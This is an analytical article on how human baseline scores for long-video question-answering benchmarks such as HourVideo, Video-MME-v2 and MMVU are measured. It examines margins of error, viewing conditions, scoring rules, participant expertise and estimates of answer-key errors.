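The number of answer options explains almost none of the spread in human accuracy. HourVideo's experts would score 85% if they knew 81% of the answers and guessed evenly among five options for the rest. With four options, as in LVBench, they would score 86%. Sampling error cannot explain the whole spread either, because the interval for HourVideo ends at about 91%, far below people's score on the walking tours.

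Viewing conditions could explain more of the 15-point gap between HourVideo's experts and the walking-tour participants. On EgoSchema, people with a time limit or missing frames scored about 8 points lower than the others. If HourVideo's experts had to hurry or answer from memory, a similar loss would explain about half of the gap. There is no evidence that they did, but the description of the test doesn't rule it out.

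The kind of question is unlikely to be the main reason for the experts' errors on HourVideo. Anyone can answer a question about a walking tour by finding the right place and looking, while HourVideo also asks for summaries, predictions and counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the camera wearer had cooked mashed potatoes in the oven. If such questions caused most of the errors, the experts should have done much better on the concrete ones. But their lowest score was on perception, which covers facts such as which items the wearer picked up and which people the wearer met. That score, 82.3%, is possible only with at least 62 answers. If these were answers to 62 separate questions, the margin of error is 9.5 points, so even the top of the interval is only about 92%. The kind of question may well be the main reason for errors on Ego-QA and MAD-QA, whose examples are so vague.

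The scores correlate more closely with who wrote the questions. People scored 94% or more on the two benchmarks where human annotators wrote the questions, and between 73% and 85% on the three where GPT-4 wrote most of them. On EgoSchema, which also has machine-written questions, people scored in the same range, at 75% and 76%, when they had no restrictions.

HourVideo's history suggests how this could happen. GPT-4 never saw the videos and worked from narrations typed by different people, in which a dishwasher might be called a "plate rack" and the same person might be an "adult" in one line and a "teenager" in another. Seven annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the results, and after further filtering four experts spent more than 300 hours (more than 250 according to the supplement) correcting what remained. Over 500 videos, 300 hours is 36 minutes per video, or roughly a minute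 and a half for each of its 25 or so questions. That is less time than the average video lasts, so the experts cannot have watched most of the videos through at normal speed in that round. The people who took the walking-tour test spent more than five times as long on each question.

Navigation is the only one of HourVideo's four groups whose questions people wrote entirely by hand, and it has the highest score, 86.7%. But that could be 13 right answers out of 15, so its lead of three or four points is very weak evidence that people do better on hand-written questions.

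The effect of who wrote the questions is hard to separate from the effects of other differences. Language models may write vaguer questions as well as more wrong answers, and the walking-tour researchers had only 70 questions to get right. A cleaner test would have people write new questions about HourVideo's recordings, then give the old and new questions to the same participants with no time limit.

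The selection of videos and questions probably affects accuracy too. Annotators chose 103 of 500 candidate videos for LVBench, looking for a coherent story and pictures that are easy to understand. Recordings of someone gardening or doing laundry were not made to be clear to a viewer. This could help explain LVBench's high score, although the walking tours are also unscripted and people did even better on them.

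Filters that remove questions a language model can answer without the video tend to keep questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and that a language model can guess the right answer to 40% of all the questions from common sense. The filter removes 380 of the 950 questions with correct keys but hardly any of the other 50, because a sensible guess rarely matches a wrong key. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 8%.

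HourVideo's filter removed a question if even one model guessed the answer correctly. Experts corrected the questions after this filter ran, which should have caught some of the faulty ones. LVBench's filter removed a question only if both of its models chose the marked answer, but it may still have removed many, since annotators wrote about 24 questions per hour of video and the finished benchmark has about 13. Heyward and colleagues describe no such filter for the walking tours.

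### The cost of a precise human baseline

A margin of 3 points would be enough to tell 85% from 90%, which HourVideo's test could not do. For unrelated questions, the number needed at a score of 85% is

1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 544

With 15 questions per video and a correlation of 0.05 between answers about the same video, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of 1.7, to 925 questions on 62 videos. At HourVideo's average length of 45.7 minutes, anyone taking the whole test would have to watch 47 hours of footage.

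Asking more questions about each video reduces the footage people need to watch but increases the total number of questions needed. The table shows this trade-off for HourVideo, assuming that people watch each video once at normal speed and then spend two minutes on each question to read it, recheck the video and answer.

| Questions per video | Questions needed | Videos | Hours of footage | Hours of answering | Total hours |
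|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 544 | 544 | 414 | 18 | 432 |
| 5 | 653 | 131 | 100 | 22 | 122 |
| 15 | 925 | 62 | 47 | 31 | 78 |
| 26 | 1,224 | 47 | 36 | 41 | 77 |

The first row is impossible in practice because HourVideo has only 500 videos. For a video of L minutes, t minutes of answering per question and a correlation of ρ, the total is lowest when the number of questions per video is

√( L(1 − ρ) / (tρ) )

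which is about 21 here. The exact number hardly matters, since the total is almost the same for 15 questions per video and for 26.

The correlation matters more, and none of these studies reports one. If it were 0.10 instead of 0.05, a test with 15 questions per video would need about 1,306 questions, 87 videos and 66 hours of footage. A pilot test on a dozen videos would give a rough estimate of it, and so would the existing human answers if the researchers published them question by question.

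A higher score is cheaper to measure. If people score 95%, a margin of 3 points takes 203 unrelated questions instead of 544.

Twenty people could split the 78 hours of work by taking three or four videos each. That comes to about four hours per person, close to what the walking-tour participants did. The result would also depend less on one person's ability, although the margin would need to allow for differences between people. Having ten people answer every question, as Heyward and colleagues did, would multiply the hours by ten. This helps find mistakes in the answer key, but it narrows the margin much less than spending the same hours on new questions and videos.

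HourVideo took more than 800 hours of human work to build, so spending another 78 hours to get a precise human score would have added less than a tenth to that total. Even if people needed 8.5 minutes for each of the 925 questions, as they did on the walking tours, the test would take 131 hours, about a sixth of the time spent building the benchmark.

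## What human figures exist for Video-MME and LongVideoBench?

Video-MME and LongVideoBench both came out in 2024 without a human baseline. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai et al., 2024) reports scores only for models, and the supplement to the 2025 conference version does not add a human score. The project page for *LongVideoBench* (Wu, Li et al., 2024) ranks 35 models and lists no human score.

Video-MME's successor, *Video-MME-v2* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), does report a human score. People scored 90.7, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 49.4. These numbers come from a scoring rule for groups of questions, so they are not percentages of correct answers.

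The human score of 90.7 is for the new benchmark, not the original Video-MME. The two share a name but have different videos and questions. The new questions have eight options instead of four, and 99% of the new videos last less than 20 minutes, while a third of the original videos last between 30 minutes and an hour.

Without a human baseline, high model scores on Video-MME are hard to interpret. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro with subtitles matched the answer key on 81.3% of questions. That is well below human accuracy if people would score 95%, but close to it if they would score 83%. The project page for the benchmark's successor, *Video-MME v2*, describes scores on the original as gradually saturating. Scores can level off because models have caught up with careful viewers or because many of the questions they still miss have label errors, and a human test would help to tell which.

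### How the annotators watched

Researchers who work on vision-language models wrote Video-MME's questions. They watched each video in full, then rewatched it as needed while writing three questions. A different annotator checked the wording, the options and the marked answer. Fu and colleagues mention no time limit and do not state whether the annotators had the sound on. At least some of them must have had sound or subtitles, because answering one question about a date requires both an on-screen caption and a spoken reference to Yosemite National Park.

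LongVideoBench has 6,678 questions about 3,763 videos, which last from eight seconds to an hour and average just under eight minutes. Its annotators were trained contractors who worked three hours a day in a controlled setting. They saw subtitles at the bottom of the picture. They had to watch the whole video before they began writing, and could then go back to any point. It is unclear whether they could hear the audio.

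Writing, checking and revising the questions took 1,500 hours, or about 13 minutes per question. Watching every video once takes about 494 hours, so the annotators had time to do much more than watch each video once.

### Why this is not a measure of accuracy

Each group of annotators wrote its benchmark's answer key, so their agreement with the key doesn't show how well another viewer would do. Both groups also had better viewing conditions than many test-takers get, but that doesn't establish that people would score close to 100% under the same rules.

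LongVideoBench's annotators also started from the answer. For one type of question, they were instructed to find an action, pause the video, describe the scene as the question and use the action as the answer. A test-taker given that description may have to search an hour of video for the scene.

In one example from Wu and colleagues, the test-taker must say what has changed about a woman's black backpack between the opening of the video and the moment when she comes down from a hill with tall rocks. The annotator had presumably noticed both moments before writing the question. The test-taker has to find and compare them, although this question gives the time of each, which removes most of the search.

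Annotators can also skip passages that are dark or confusing, while test-takers have to answer whatever question they get. The colleagues who check the questions are closer to test-takers, but they can see the marked answer. On LongVideoBench, they found problems with a fifth of the annotations, counting questions filed under the wrong type.

The annotators' viewing rules are still useful for designing a human test because they show what a person needs to have a fair chance of matching the answer key. Seven of LongVideoBench's 17 question types, covering about 40% of the questions, refer to a subtitle. One asks which objects are in the room when a certain line appears. People without subtitles or sound would have great difficulty finding that moment, however carefully they watched.

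Video-MME needs separate human scores with and without sound. On its long videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.4% from frames alone, 73.6% with audio and 77.4% with subtitles. People might gain more or less than that, but a single human score that doesn't state whether viewers had sound would be a poor comparison for at least some of the model results.

### How much footage a viewer would need

Temporal certificates are the closest thing to a human measurement in the original Video-MME. To produce these, Fu and colleagues sampled three videos from each of 30 categories and had extra annotators mark the footage needed to confirm the answers.

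| Videos | Average length in the sample | Median certificate | Certificate as a share of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 83 seconds | 26 seconds | 32% |
| Medium | 9.4 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 29% |
| Long | 39.8 minutes | 14.8 minutes | 37% |

These certificates are very long compared with those in other benchmarks. The median certificate for whole films in MoVQA is about nine minutes out of two hours, and a typical marked passage in CG-Bench covers less than 2% of its video. Annotators may differ in how much they include, and some may have marked everything relevant instead of the minimum. If the long-video figure is right, people given five minutes per question would have far too little time to watch the evidence. They might still often choose the right option, as the hurried viewers on EgoSchema did.

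The certificates cannot replace a human score because they do not measure how often people find the evidence. The extra annotators may also have found marked answers that no footage supported, but Fu and colleagues report no such cases.

Measuring the missing human score for LongVideoBench would take fairly little work. Its validation set, the part with public answers, has 1,337 questions on 752 videos. If those videos have the benchmark's average length, watching each one once and spending two minutes on each question would take about 143 hours, less than a tenth of the time spent writing and checking the benchmark. If the human score were near 90%, the margin of error would be under two points, before accounting for questions that share a video.

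### The human test on Video-MME-v2

Video-MME-v2 has 800 videos, averaging 10.4 minutes, with four questions about each. Twelve annotators spent about 2,200 hours choosing the videos and writing the questions. A separate team of 50 reviewers then spent about 1,100 hours checking them and answering all 3,200 questions to produce the human score. They matched the answer key on 94.9% of questions.

This human test is much larger than HourVideo's, which had 213 questions, or the walking tours', which had 70. If all answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on 94.9% is only 0.8 points. With four questions per video, a correlation of 0.20 between answers about the same video would raise it to only 1.0 points.

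The viewing conditions are less clear. The reviewers could hear the audio, but the *Video-MME-v2* team do not report:

- whether there was a time limit
- whether reviewers could pause and replay
- whether they read the questions before watching
- how many people answered each question
- whether they answered before or after the final corrections

The reviewers also had prior exposure to at least some of the questions, since checking them was their main job.

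It seems that nobody had to rush. The 800 videos last about 139 hours in total, so 1,100 hours would be enough to watch each one nearly eight times. At least two reviewers checked each video, in two rounds. If two reviewers watched every video in full in both rounds, that would take about 555 hours and leave 545 for everything else, including the test. The remaining time works out to about 40 minutes per video, for ten minutes of footage and four questions. The actual split could be very different, because the team reports only the total.

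### How the grouped score works

Each video's four questions form a group, and the group gets one score. The benchmark has two kinds of group. A consistency group tests one skill in four ways, such as counting the players in a single frame and then counting how often an action occurs across several clips. If a test-taker gets N of the four questions right, the group's score is

(N / 4)²

or 6.25% for one right answer, 25% for two, 56.25% for three and 100% for all four.

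The questions in a coherence group follow a chain of reasoning. In a story where a character fakes his death, they might go from the signs that he is dead to the details that don't fit, then to his motive and the conclusion. Only correct answers before the first mistake count. *Video-MME-v2* does not specify whether the result is then squared, but the project page describes the cut-off as an addition to the squared scoring, which implies that it is. The overall score is the average over all groups.

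One of the published groups is about a shell game, in which a host hides a ball under one of several shells and moves them around. The questions, in order, are:

1. Is the ball under any of the shells?
2. Which shell is it under at the end?
3. Which shell was it under after the first of the two swaps?
4. Which shell was it under to begin with?

The paper doesn't label this group as either kind, so the table shows what a viewer would get under each rule, assuming both rules square the result.

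| Questions answered correctly | Consistency score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 100% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 56.25% | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 56.25% | 0% |

Under ordinary scoring, the last three viewers would all get 75%. The coherence rule especially penalizes a viewer who misreads the first question and gets everything else right.

The first question in this group has only three options (yes, no and "cannot be determined"), although the benchmark nominally gives every question eight. Chance accuracy is therefore slightly above the stated 12.5%. Random guessing scores lower under grouped scoring, about 4% for a consistency group with eight options per question.

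People scored 91.7 on consistency groups and 88.9 on coherence groups. Their scores fell as the material became more complex, from 94.8 on questions about gathering information to 91.1 on order and change over time and 87.9 on complex reasoning. One mistake in a group lowers the group's score by at least 44 points, so the 6.9-point drop from the easiest level to the hardest amounts to only roughly one extra mistake in every six groups, or about four more wrong answers per hundred questions.

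### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

People lead Gemini 3 Pro by 28.8 points on ordinary accuracy (94.9% to 66.1%) and by 41.3 points on the grouped score (90.7 to 49.4). *Video-MME-v2* argues that the grouped score is the better measure, because the model's drop from 66.1 to 49.4 shows that it cannot answer related questions consistently.

Squaring lowers the score for every group in which a test-taker gets some questions right and others wrong, and there will be many such groups even if the mistakes are scattered at random. Suppose someone has the same chance p of answering each question correctly, and a mistake on one question says nothing about the others. Their expected score on a consistency group is

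p² + p(1 − p) / 4

For Gemini 3 Pro, with p at 0.661, this gives 49.3. Its actual score on consistency groups was 50.8. The same calculation works for other test-takers:

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Expected score if mistakes are unrelated | Actual score on consistency groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3 | 9.9 |

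The match is approximate because the accuracy figures cover both kinds of group, but the formula still predicts all four scores to within 1.5 points from accuracy alone. The extra 12.5 points in the gap mostly follow from squaring a lower score, so they are weak evidence that models are less consistent than people.

Mistakes on questions in the same group might be unrelated. In one published group, the questions are about the colour of an assassin's cloak, the animal that a monster resembles, the colour of a man's eyes and the weapons in a fight on an ice field. All four test visual recognition, but a viewer who missed the cloak could easily have noticed the eyes.

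Coherence groups are harder to analyse this way because their questions get more difficult from first to last. A test-taker who makes mistakes mainly on the last question loses little from the cut-off.

### Differences between the human and model tests

The 28.8-point gap in ordinary accuracy is easier to interpret, but people and models still took different tests.

| Test-taker | What they received | Accuracy | Grouped score |
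|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video with sound | 94.9% | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | One frame per second, with sound | 66.1% | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | One frame per second, no sound | 56.8% | 38.2 |
| GPT-5 | 50 frames, with subtitles | 55.6% | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 frames, no subtitles | 44.7% | 26.4 |

No human score exists for the silent version, so only the first Gemini row can be compared with the human score under the same sound conditions. In that row, the model still received one frame per second from compressed video. On EgoSchema, people who watched at that frame rate scored about 8 points lower than people with no constraint, though the margin of error is wide.

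GPT-5 received far less of each video, only 50 frames. In a video of average length, those frames are about 12 seconds apart. People scored about 30 points lower on CG-Bench when they saw stills with almost the same spacing. The benchmarks have different questions, so we can't subtract 30 points from 94.9% to estimate how people would score on GPT-5's frames, but missing footage could explain much of GPT-5's 39-point deficit. The number of frames does affect models' scores, as the open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 48.9% with 64 frames and 55.9% with 512.

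The way the team built the benchmark may also have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score. They removed questions it could answer from the text alone and used it throughout the writing to find weak wrong options. Annotators then revised the questions until they were hard enough to separate strong test-takers from weak ones. If annotators tended to keep the questions that Gemini got wrong, its score would understate how well it does on questions that weren't tuned against it. It still scored higher than every other model in the paper.

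## Who are the participants, and does expertise raise the score?

The results table in *Video-MME-v2* lists people's score under "Human Expert", but the people were the team's 50 quality reviewers, and nothing in the paper suggests that they knew the videos' subjects especially well. In papers on video benchmarks, "expert" can mean at least three things:

- A trained annotator, someone practised at labelling videos or checking questions. Video-MME-v2's reviewers fit this description, as do HourVideo's experts, the data-labelling staff who took EgoSchema's test, and the annotators who took the tests on Ego-QA and MAD-QA.
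- A specialist in the video's subject. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MMVU*, tested graduate students on videos about university subjects, and Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues (2025), in *Ego-EXTRA*, tested people such as a bike shop manager on videos of practical work.
- An author of the benchmark. Two of the five people who took the MMVU test were authors, and *CinePile* (2024), a benchmark of film clips, gives its authors a separate score.

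CG-Bench used volunteers for its stills test, and *MMWorld* (Xuehai He and colleagues, 2024) used crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Nobody has reported who took part for LVBench.

None of these studies compares specialists with non-specialists on the same questions under the same conditions, so they don't show how much expertise raises a score. Expertise probably matters little for most long videos, since counting how often a walker passes an H&M, for example, takes no training. It matters more when the answer depends on facts that the video doesn't contain.

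### Knowledge of the subject

MMVU has 3,000 questions of that sort, in 27 subjects from dentistry to law. In one video, a person blows through a tube into a clear liquid, which turns cloudy. The question is how many grams of solid form if 2.24 litres of gas react. A viewer has to recognise carbon dioxide and limewater, know that they produce calcium carbonate, and work out that 2.24 litres is a tenth of a mole, which gives 10 grams. The videos are silent and average only 51 seconds, so viewers hardly have to search them.

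Zhao and colleagues drew 120 questions at random, 30 from each of four disciplines. The participants were three graduate students, in biology, anaesthesiology and East Asian literature, and two of the authors. They worked alone, in three phases:

1. Closed-book: they had 3.5 hours and no reference material.
2. Open-book: they had up to four hours to review any answers they felt unsure about, using the internet and textbooks. Nobody told them which answers were wrong.
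3. Oracle: they revised each wrong answer with the help of the annotators' notes on the knowledge it required, and anything they found online.

| Phase | Science | Healthcare | Humanities and social sciences | Engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 54.7% | 42.7% | 44.7% | 56.7% | 49.7% |
| Open-book | 86.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Oracle | 95.3% | 93.3% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% |

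Zhao and colleagues describe the closed-book score as an average over four participants but list five. The scores fit five participants. With 30 questions per discipline, five people give 150 answers, and 82 correct answers make 54.7%. Four people would give 120 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 120 makes 54.7%. *MMVU*'s conference version, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, also lists five people.

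The 37-point gain between the first two phases is far too large to be due to chance. Most of it probably came from looking things up, but the second phase also gave people more time and another chance to watch. The closed-book limit allowed an average of 105 seconds per question, and watching a typical video once took about half of that.

These scores don't show what a specialist can do in their own field. Judging by the counts, all five people answered all 120 questions, so the literature student also answered questions on chemistry and circuits. Without books, the group did best in engineering, which none of the three students studied, though the two authors may have known some of it, since it includes computer science. The group did worst in healthcare, despite including the anaesthesiology student. Comparing that student's healthcare score with the other four people's would be a small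 but direct test of expertise. Zhao and colleagues have those answers but publish only the averages.

People outscored GPT-4o only when they could consult books. The model scored 66.7% on the full test set, 17 points above people without books and 20 points below people with them. Zhao and colleagues use the open-book score as their main human reference. That seems reasonable for measuring what people can do at work, where they can look things up, but the model had to rely on what it learned in training.

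MMWorld also covers specialist subjects, including business, medicine and engineering, but its participants were mostly not specialists. Its 1,559 questions, written or checked by people, cover 417 videos that average 102 seconds. Three groups of crowd workers scored 33.2%, 37.7% and 34.8%, compared with 26.3% for random choice.

The spread between the best and worst group was therefore 4.4 points overall. Within disciplines, it ranged from 2.8 points on physical tasks such as assembling furniture to 8.5 points on technology and engineering. The technology and engineering percentages fit a set of 94 questions, of which the best group got 48 right and the worst got 40, a difference of only eight. Xuehai He and colleagues did not sort the groups by expertise either, so the spread shows only how much similar groups can differ.

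The overall scores depend heavily on one discipline, art and sports. Judging by the percentages, it accounts for 775 questions, or half the total. The groups scored between 25% and 30% on those questions, barely better than guessing, and between 41% and 45% on the rest.

Xuehai He and colleagues also tested students on 75 of the videos. The students scored 43.8%, below GPT-4V's 48.8%, and the researchers attribute this to questions that need specialist knowledge. That is plausible for medicine and business, but it doesn't explain why the crowd workers scored only 51% to 54% on physical tasks. Careless work may be part of the reason. The workers needed a good record on earlier tasks to qualify, but they earned 20 cents per assignment, which gave them little incentive to watch a video twice.

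MMWorld uses "expert" in another sense, as a label for questions that all three workers got wrong. If the workers guessed at random among four options, 42% of the questions (0.75³) would get that label. GPT-4V's correct answer to such a question may reflect knowledge that most people lack, or the workers may just have been unlucky.

### Participants who helped make the test

Ego-EXTRA's experts were a bike shop manager, a bakery manager, a home cook and someone experienced in assembling furniture. During recording, each expert watched a trainee's work through a smartphone camera the trainee wore, and gave advice through earbuds. The trainees had never done the tasks before.

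The same experts later answered 217 of the benchmark's questions while watching the relevant clips, and scored 89.65%. If the questions were independent of one another, the margin of error would be about 4 points. The experts scored 81.8% on questions about the kitchen, 87.5% on the bike workshop, 90.9% on the bakery and 100% on assembly.

The difficulty is that the answer key comes from what particular experts said. A language model extracted the trainees' questions and the experts' replies from the transcripts, then wrote four wrong answers for each question. Annotators then removed unsuitable questions. In one example, a trainee asks which wheel to take off first, and the marked answer is the front wheel because the expert said so. Another competent mechanic might have started with the back wheel.

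So the 89.65% partly measures how often experts agree with their own earlier advice. Ragusa and colleagues do not state whether each expert answered questions from their own sessions, but it seems likely, since there were four experts and four settings. They tested no one else. Testing mechanics who took no part in the recordings and people who had never repaired a bike would give a much better comparison. If the outside mechanics scored 75% and the beginners 50%, expertise would add 25 points, and the original experts' further lead of about 15 would come from having supplied the answers.

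CinePile reports separate scores for its own authors, who scored 86.00%, and other participants, who scored 73.21%. The second score is, by coincidence, the same as the human score on MAD-QA. CinePile's test set contains 4,941 five-option questions, mostly written by language models, about 148 film clips. Clips in the whole dataset average 160 seconds.

| Questions about | Other participants | Authors | Difference |
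|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and relationships | 82.9% | 92.0% | +9.1 |
| Story and plot | 75.0% | 87.5% | +12.5 |
| Setting and technical details | 73.0% | 71.2% | −1.8 |
| Order, timing and counts | 75.5% | 100% | +24.5 |
| Themes | 64.9% | 75.0% | +10.1 |
| Overall | 73.2% | 86.0% | +12.8 |

*CinePile* says it reports its authors' score separately because they watched carefully and went back over a clip when they needed to. They had also gone through the test questions several times to fix faults, and had reviewed all those that were hard for a language model. The 12.8 points should therefore not be read as the value of expertise.

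The pattern across categories fits the rewatching explanation. The authors gained most on questions about order, timing and counts, which a second look can often settle. One such question, which knowledge of cinema would hardly help answer, asks what a man named Antonio does first after revealing what a letter contained. A participant answered that he gazes at the water, which he does for most of the scene, but he hangs his head first.

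The samples may be too small for this pattern to mean much. *CinePile* does not report their size. In an earlier study, 25 graduate students answered ten questions each, but the scores in the table come from a second study, done after the authors removed questions with ambiguous answers. The smallest samples that fit the overall scores are 50 answers from authors and 56 from others. With samples of that size, the 12.8-point gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

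### Prior exposure

A participant has prior exposure if they wrote, checked or saw the questions before answering them for the human score. HourVideo had experts answer questions only about videos they had not annotated, while Video-MME-v2 let a reviewer who could check questions, discuss them with the annotators and confirm the changes also answer them for the human score.

Testing people who have already reviewed the questions can raise the score in two ways. Suppose newcomers would match the answer key on 85 out of 100 questions. If the reviewers remember the marked answer to three of the other 15, they score 88. If they also objected to the key on another four, and the annotators changed those answers to the ones the reviewers preferred, the reviewers score 92.

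The extra points from those four changes are harmless if the old key was wrong, because newcomers who watch carefully will get them too. But if the reviewers were mistaken, the new key contains their mistake, and a newcomer who answers correctly loses a point. Prior exposure could occasionally lower a reviewer's score, when the reviewer remembers an option that has since changed, but it should mostly raise scores.

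The size of the bias in Video-MME-v2's 94.9% is unknown. *Video-MME-v2* does not report whether reviewers answered before or after seeing the marked answers, or how often they answered questions they had already checked. The name of one review stage, "independent blind testing", suggests that the marked answers were hidden, but the paper describes this stage only as several rounds of checks. The bias can't be estimated from CinePile either, because its authors differed from the other participants in how they watched as well as in what they had seen before.

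The problem would have been easy to avoid. If two of the 50 reviewers check a video, the other 48 can answer its questions as newcomers. Comparing their scores with those of the two who checked it would measure the bias directly.

Under HourVideo's rule, experts who have annotated other videos still have some advantage over people new to the benchmark. They know what kinds of question to expect and may have learned what the wrong options tend to look like. This should help much less than remembering an answer.

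### Average, best participant and majority vote

The same answers can give different human scores depending on how researchers combine them. MMVU's 86.8% is the share of all five people's answers that were right. This average estimates how well one person from the group would do, so it is the natural comparison for a model that answers each question once.

The best participant's score is higher, but some of that is luck. If 26 equally able people each answered 27 questions, about as many as in the walking-tour test, and had an 85% chance of getting each one right, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them got 26 or 27 right, a score of 96% or more. A fair way to measure the best participant is to choose them using one set of questions and test them on another.

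A majority vote can beat every individual in the group. Take three people who are each right 85% of the time on questions with two options, and suppose that their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 ≈ 0.94

The vote reaches 94% because it fails only when at least two people get the same question wrong, which rarely happens if their errors are independent. When a question has more than two options, people who are wrong may also choose different answers, which helps the vote further but means researchers need a rule for ties.

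In practice, people make many of the same mistakes. They may all miss an event in a dark scene, misread the same ambiguous question or be marked wrong by the same faulty answer key. Suppose all three get the same 10% of questions wrong, and their other errors are independent. Each person is still right 85% of the time, but their majority vote is now right only 89% of the time. If they shared all their errors, the vote would be right only 85% of the time.

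The design of some benchmarks makes viewers more likely to make the same mistakes. Video-MME-v2 requires every question to have at least one wrong option that fits part of the evidence but contradicts a small detail. Viewers who miss the detail will tend to choose that same option, so the eight options spread out their errors less than one might expect.

A score is therefore hard to interpret when researchers don't state how they combined participants' answers, as with HourVideo's three experts. If three equally accurate people made independent errors on two-option questions and their majority vote was right 85% of the time, each person would have been right only about 76% of the time.

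## How many of the marked answers are wrong?

On LVBench and Video-MME-v2, people matched the answer key so often that at most about one marked answer in 20 can be wrong, unless the participants made the same mistakes as the annotators. On EgoSchema, people matched the key less often, so nearly one in four could be wrong. The true rates may be much lower than these limits.

Checks of the answers narrow this down a little. Benchmark builders often report how many questions they removed or revised before release, which hints at how many faults they missed. A 2026 audit also looked for faults in benchmarks already public.

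### Errors caught before release

EgoSchema's annotators rejected between three-quarters and four-fifths of the machine-written questions in their first round of checks. Since 5,063 questions passed both rounds, the annotators must have started with roughly 20,000 to 26,000.

Many of the rejected questions may have had correct marked answers. Annotators rejected a question if its marked answer was wrong, its wording was faulty, another option was also right, or less than 30 seconds of footage was enough to confirm the answer. Mangalam and colleagues report one total for all these reasons combined.

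The second round is more informative, because it shows how much the first one missed. More than 97% of the questions passed, so annotators rejected up to 3%. If they caught a share d of the faults that were still there, the share of faulty questions in the finished benchmark is

0.03 × (1 − d) / (0.97 × d)

The share of questions still faulty would then be 0.8% if the second-round annotators caught 80% of the faults left by the first round, 3.1% if they caught half and 9.3% if they caught a quarter. Nobody knows the detection rate d, but it could well be low, because the first round had already removed the obvious faults and an event that one annotator overlooks is easy for the next to overlook too. The share of wrong answers would be lower than these figures, since some of the faults would be short certificates. Mangalam and colleagues planned a crowd-sourced errata board for the mistakes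 they expected to remain.

LongVideoBench's checkers found problems with a fifth of its annotations. Suppose half of those problems were wrong answers, affecting 10% of all questions. If the checkers caught four out of every five wrong answers, another 2.5% of the marked answers would still be wrong. People spent more than 700 hours checking and correcting HourVideo's questions, but we can't calculate an error rate from that.

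Far fewer questions failed the checks in *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that people wrote by hand. It has 100 videos averaging 109 minutes, with one set of questions about the pictures and another that needs both pictures and sound. Quality control removed 46 of 1,664 questions from the first set (2.8%) and 79 of 1,141 from the second (6.9%). Some of the removed questions had correct answers, because quality control also removed questions that a model could answer from the wording, the pictures or the sound alone.

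VideoOdyssey also weakens the evidence that people score higher on hand-written questions. People matched its answer key on 84.4% of the picture questions and 80.7% of the others, no better than HourVideo's experts did on mostly machine-written questions.

### An audit of released benchmarks

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, audited 115 public video benchmarks, including EgoSchema, HourVideo, LVBench, Video-MME and LongVideoBench. They looked at questions that a model had got wrong, and tried to establish why:

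1. A model answered up to about 300 questions from each benchmark, using 32 frames per video. The model was Gemini 3.5 Flash for most benchmarks and Claude Opus 5 for a group added later.
2. Two AI judges received the same frames, the question and options, the marked answer, and the model's wrong answer with its reasoning. They decided whether the model or the question was at fault.
3. A further check used up to 128 frames, to find cases where the first 32 had missed the evidence.
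4. The researchers set aside failures on which the judges disagreed, along with those that lacked the further check or turned out to depend on exactly which frames the model saw.

Label errors, which here include ambiguous answers and questions paired with the wrong video, accounted for 5% of the 6,863 remaining failures. The median share per benchmark was 2.1%, but on one benchmark it was over a quarter.

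These percentages are shares of the model's failures, so the shares of all questions are much smaller. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and 5% of its failures come from label errors, those errors affect 5% of 30%, or 1.5% of all questions. Label errors make up a larger share of a better model's failures. If the same 1.5% of questions were mislabelled, they would account for 30% of the failures of a model that failed on only 5% of questions. Song and colleagues estimate that label errors lower a model's score by 0.8 points on the median benchmark, but by more than 10 points on two, TempCompass and UCF101-AD.

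The paper's detailed tables give much higher figures than its text. They list the annotation as the cause of 21.4% of 4,618 failures by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.0% of 2,322 failures by Claude Opus 5, or about 16% overall. The share is over a quarter on 13 benchmarks, compared with one in the text. Part of the difference comes from a fault in the test, which gave Gemini option lists containing only letters on five benchmarks. Excluding those answers lowers Gemini's share to about 16%. The tables may also use a broader category than the text, including other problems with the data, so their figures for individual benchmarks could overstate the number of wrong answers.

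| Benchmark | Failures classified | Blamed on the annotation | Share of failures | Gemini's accuracy | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 42 | 6 | 14.3% | 77% | 3.3% |
| Video-MME | 42 | 7 | 16.7% | 70% | 5.0% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 97 | 11 | 11.3% | 36% | 7.3% |
| LVBench | 87 | 13 | 14.9% | 46% | 8.1% |
| LongVideoBench | 33 | 7 | 21.2% | 60% | 8.5% |
| HourVideo | 159 | 27 | 17.0% | 21% | 13.4% |

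The last column multiplies the share of failures that were label errors by the model's failure rate. This assumes that the failures left out of the classification were like the rest, but they may well have been different. On EgoSchema, the judges disagreed about 10 of the 53 failures they examined. If all 10 were label errors, the share would be 30% instead of 14%.

The samples are also very small. LongVideoBench's 21.2% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it can't be ranked against the others.

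The method misses any wrong marked answer that the model also chose. If a model is right 70% of the time on four-option questions and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will match one in ten of the wrong marked answers. It will match more if it tends to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote them. That is a particular worry for EgoSchema and HourVideo, since language models wrote most of their answers.

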